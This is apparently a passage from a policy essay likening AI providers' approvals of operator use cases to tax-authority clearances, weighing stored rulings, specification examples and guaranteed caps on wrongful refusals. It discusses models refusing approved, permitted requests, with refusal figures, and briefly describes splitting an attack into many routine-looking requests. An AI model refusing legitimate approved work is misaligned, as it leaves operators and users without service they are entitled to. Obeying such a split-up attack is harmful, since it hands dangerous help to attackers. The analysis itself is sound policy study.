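The provider could also store its rulings and have software find the relevant one and show it to the model. This would work rather like court precedent, and the ruling would survive a change of model. But the search may miss the ruling or find the wrong one. Software that matched cases by their bare facts could easily confuse Mr Jones's shares, which HMRC clears, with Mrs X's cash, which it doesn't.

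The model might also misapply the right ruling. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, giving a leading model the policy document lowered its agreement with the human annotators to 0.46, below the 0.60 to 0.67 range for the evaluators generally. So a model may not judge better just because it has the relevant text. A ruling about one named product should be easier to apply than a whole policy, since the provider can attach it to the account without any search.

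### Published examples

Operators use the examples in a model specification to predict what the model will do, and the provider can use them to train it. But nothing makes the model take them into account when it answers, whereas British judges must take HMRC's examples into account.

Zhang and colleagues give a case where an example seems to have failed. In the Model Spec's example, the model was supposed to write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns, but all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider the two requests directly analogous. However, a business plan for a legal product need not contain anything false, and the essay would, so a good lawyer could argue either side. That is a problem for an operator who wants to rely on the example.

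Still, examples may convey a boundary better than a description. Jordan wanted new questions that Opus 5 would sometimes refuse. Another model succeeded in 10 per cent of its attempts when given a written description of the kind of question needed, and in 70 per cent when given lists of questions that Opus 5 had refused and answered. Opus 5 itself succeeded in only 22.5 per cent when asked to write questions it would find hard to answer. An operator therefore shouldn't treat a model's prediction of its own behaviour as a ruling.

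### Promising a rate

None of these methods lets a provider guarantee that every approved request will succeed, but it could promise a maximum rate of wrongful refusals. If the hospital tool handles 100,000 questions a year and the provider promises a rate of no more than 0.1 per cent, the company should see at most about 100 wrongful refusals. If it sees 300, it can claim the refund of its fees. A promise like this suits an operator with thousands of small transactions, but it wouldn't help Martin, who has only one house.

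The provider and the operator would have to agree on who decides which refusals were wrongful. In *BMMS* (2026), three models judged how often GPT-4o broke the firm limits in its own specification, and their answers were 22.5, 35 and 42.5 per cent, though they agreed on how the tested models ranked. The two sides could avoid much of this argument by agreeing beforehand on a list of questions the model should always answer, and testing the model on it every week.

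### Refusals to keep open

A provider has good reasons not to promise too much. If HMRC clears a scheme because the applicant hid something, HMRC can still demand the tax later, but a provider can't take back working attack code. Someone may also steal an approved account, or the provider may discover a danger it didn't know about when it gave the approval.

A guarantee for each step could also protect a harmful plan, as the court feared in Liberty Global's case. Someone approved for security work could split an attack into 50 requests that each look like routine testing. If the provider had promised to answer every request of that kind, the model would have to keep answering even if the fortieth request made the purpose clear.

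But if a provider can still refuse anything it dislikes, its approval is worth very little. The provider could list the kinds of requests it may still refuse, explain them with examples, and have a person review any other refusal of an approved request within an hour or so. The list for the overdose tool could be short. The model should tell a nurse how much of a drug is dangerous, but it can still refuse to explain how to poison a patient undetected.
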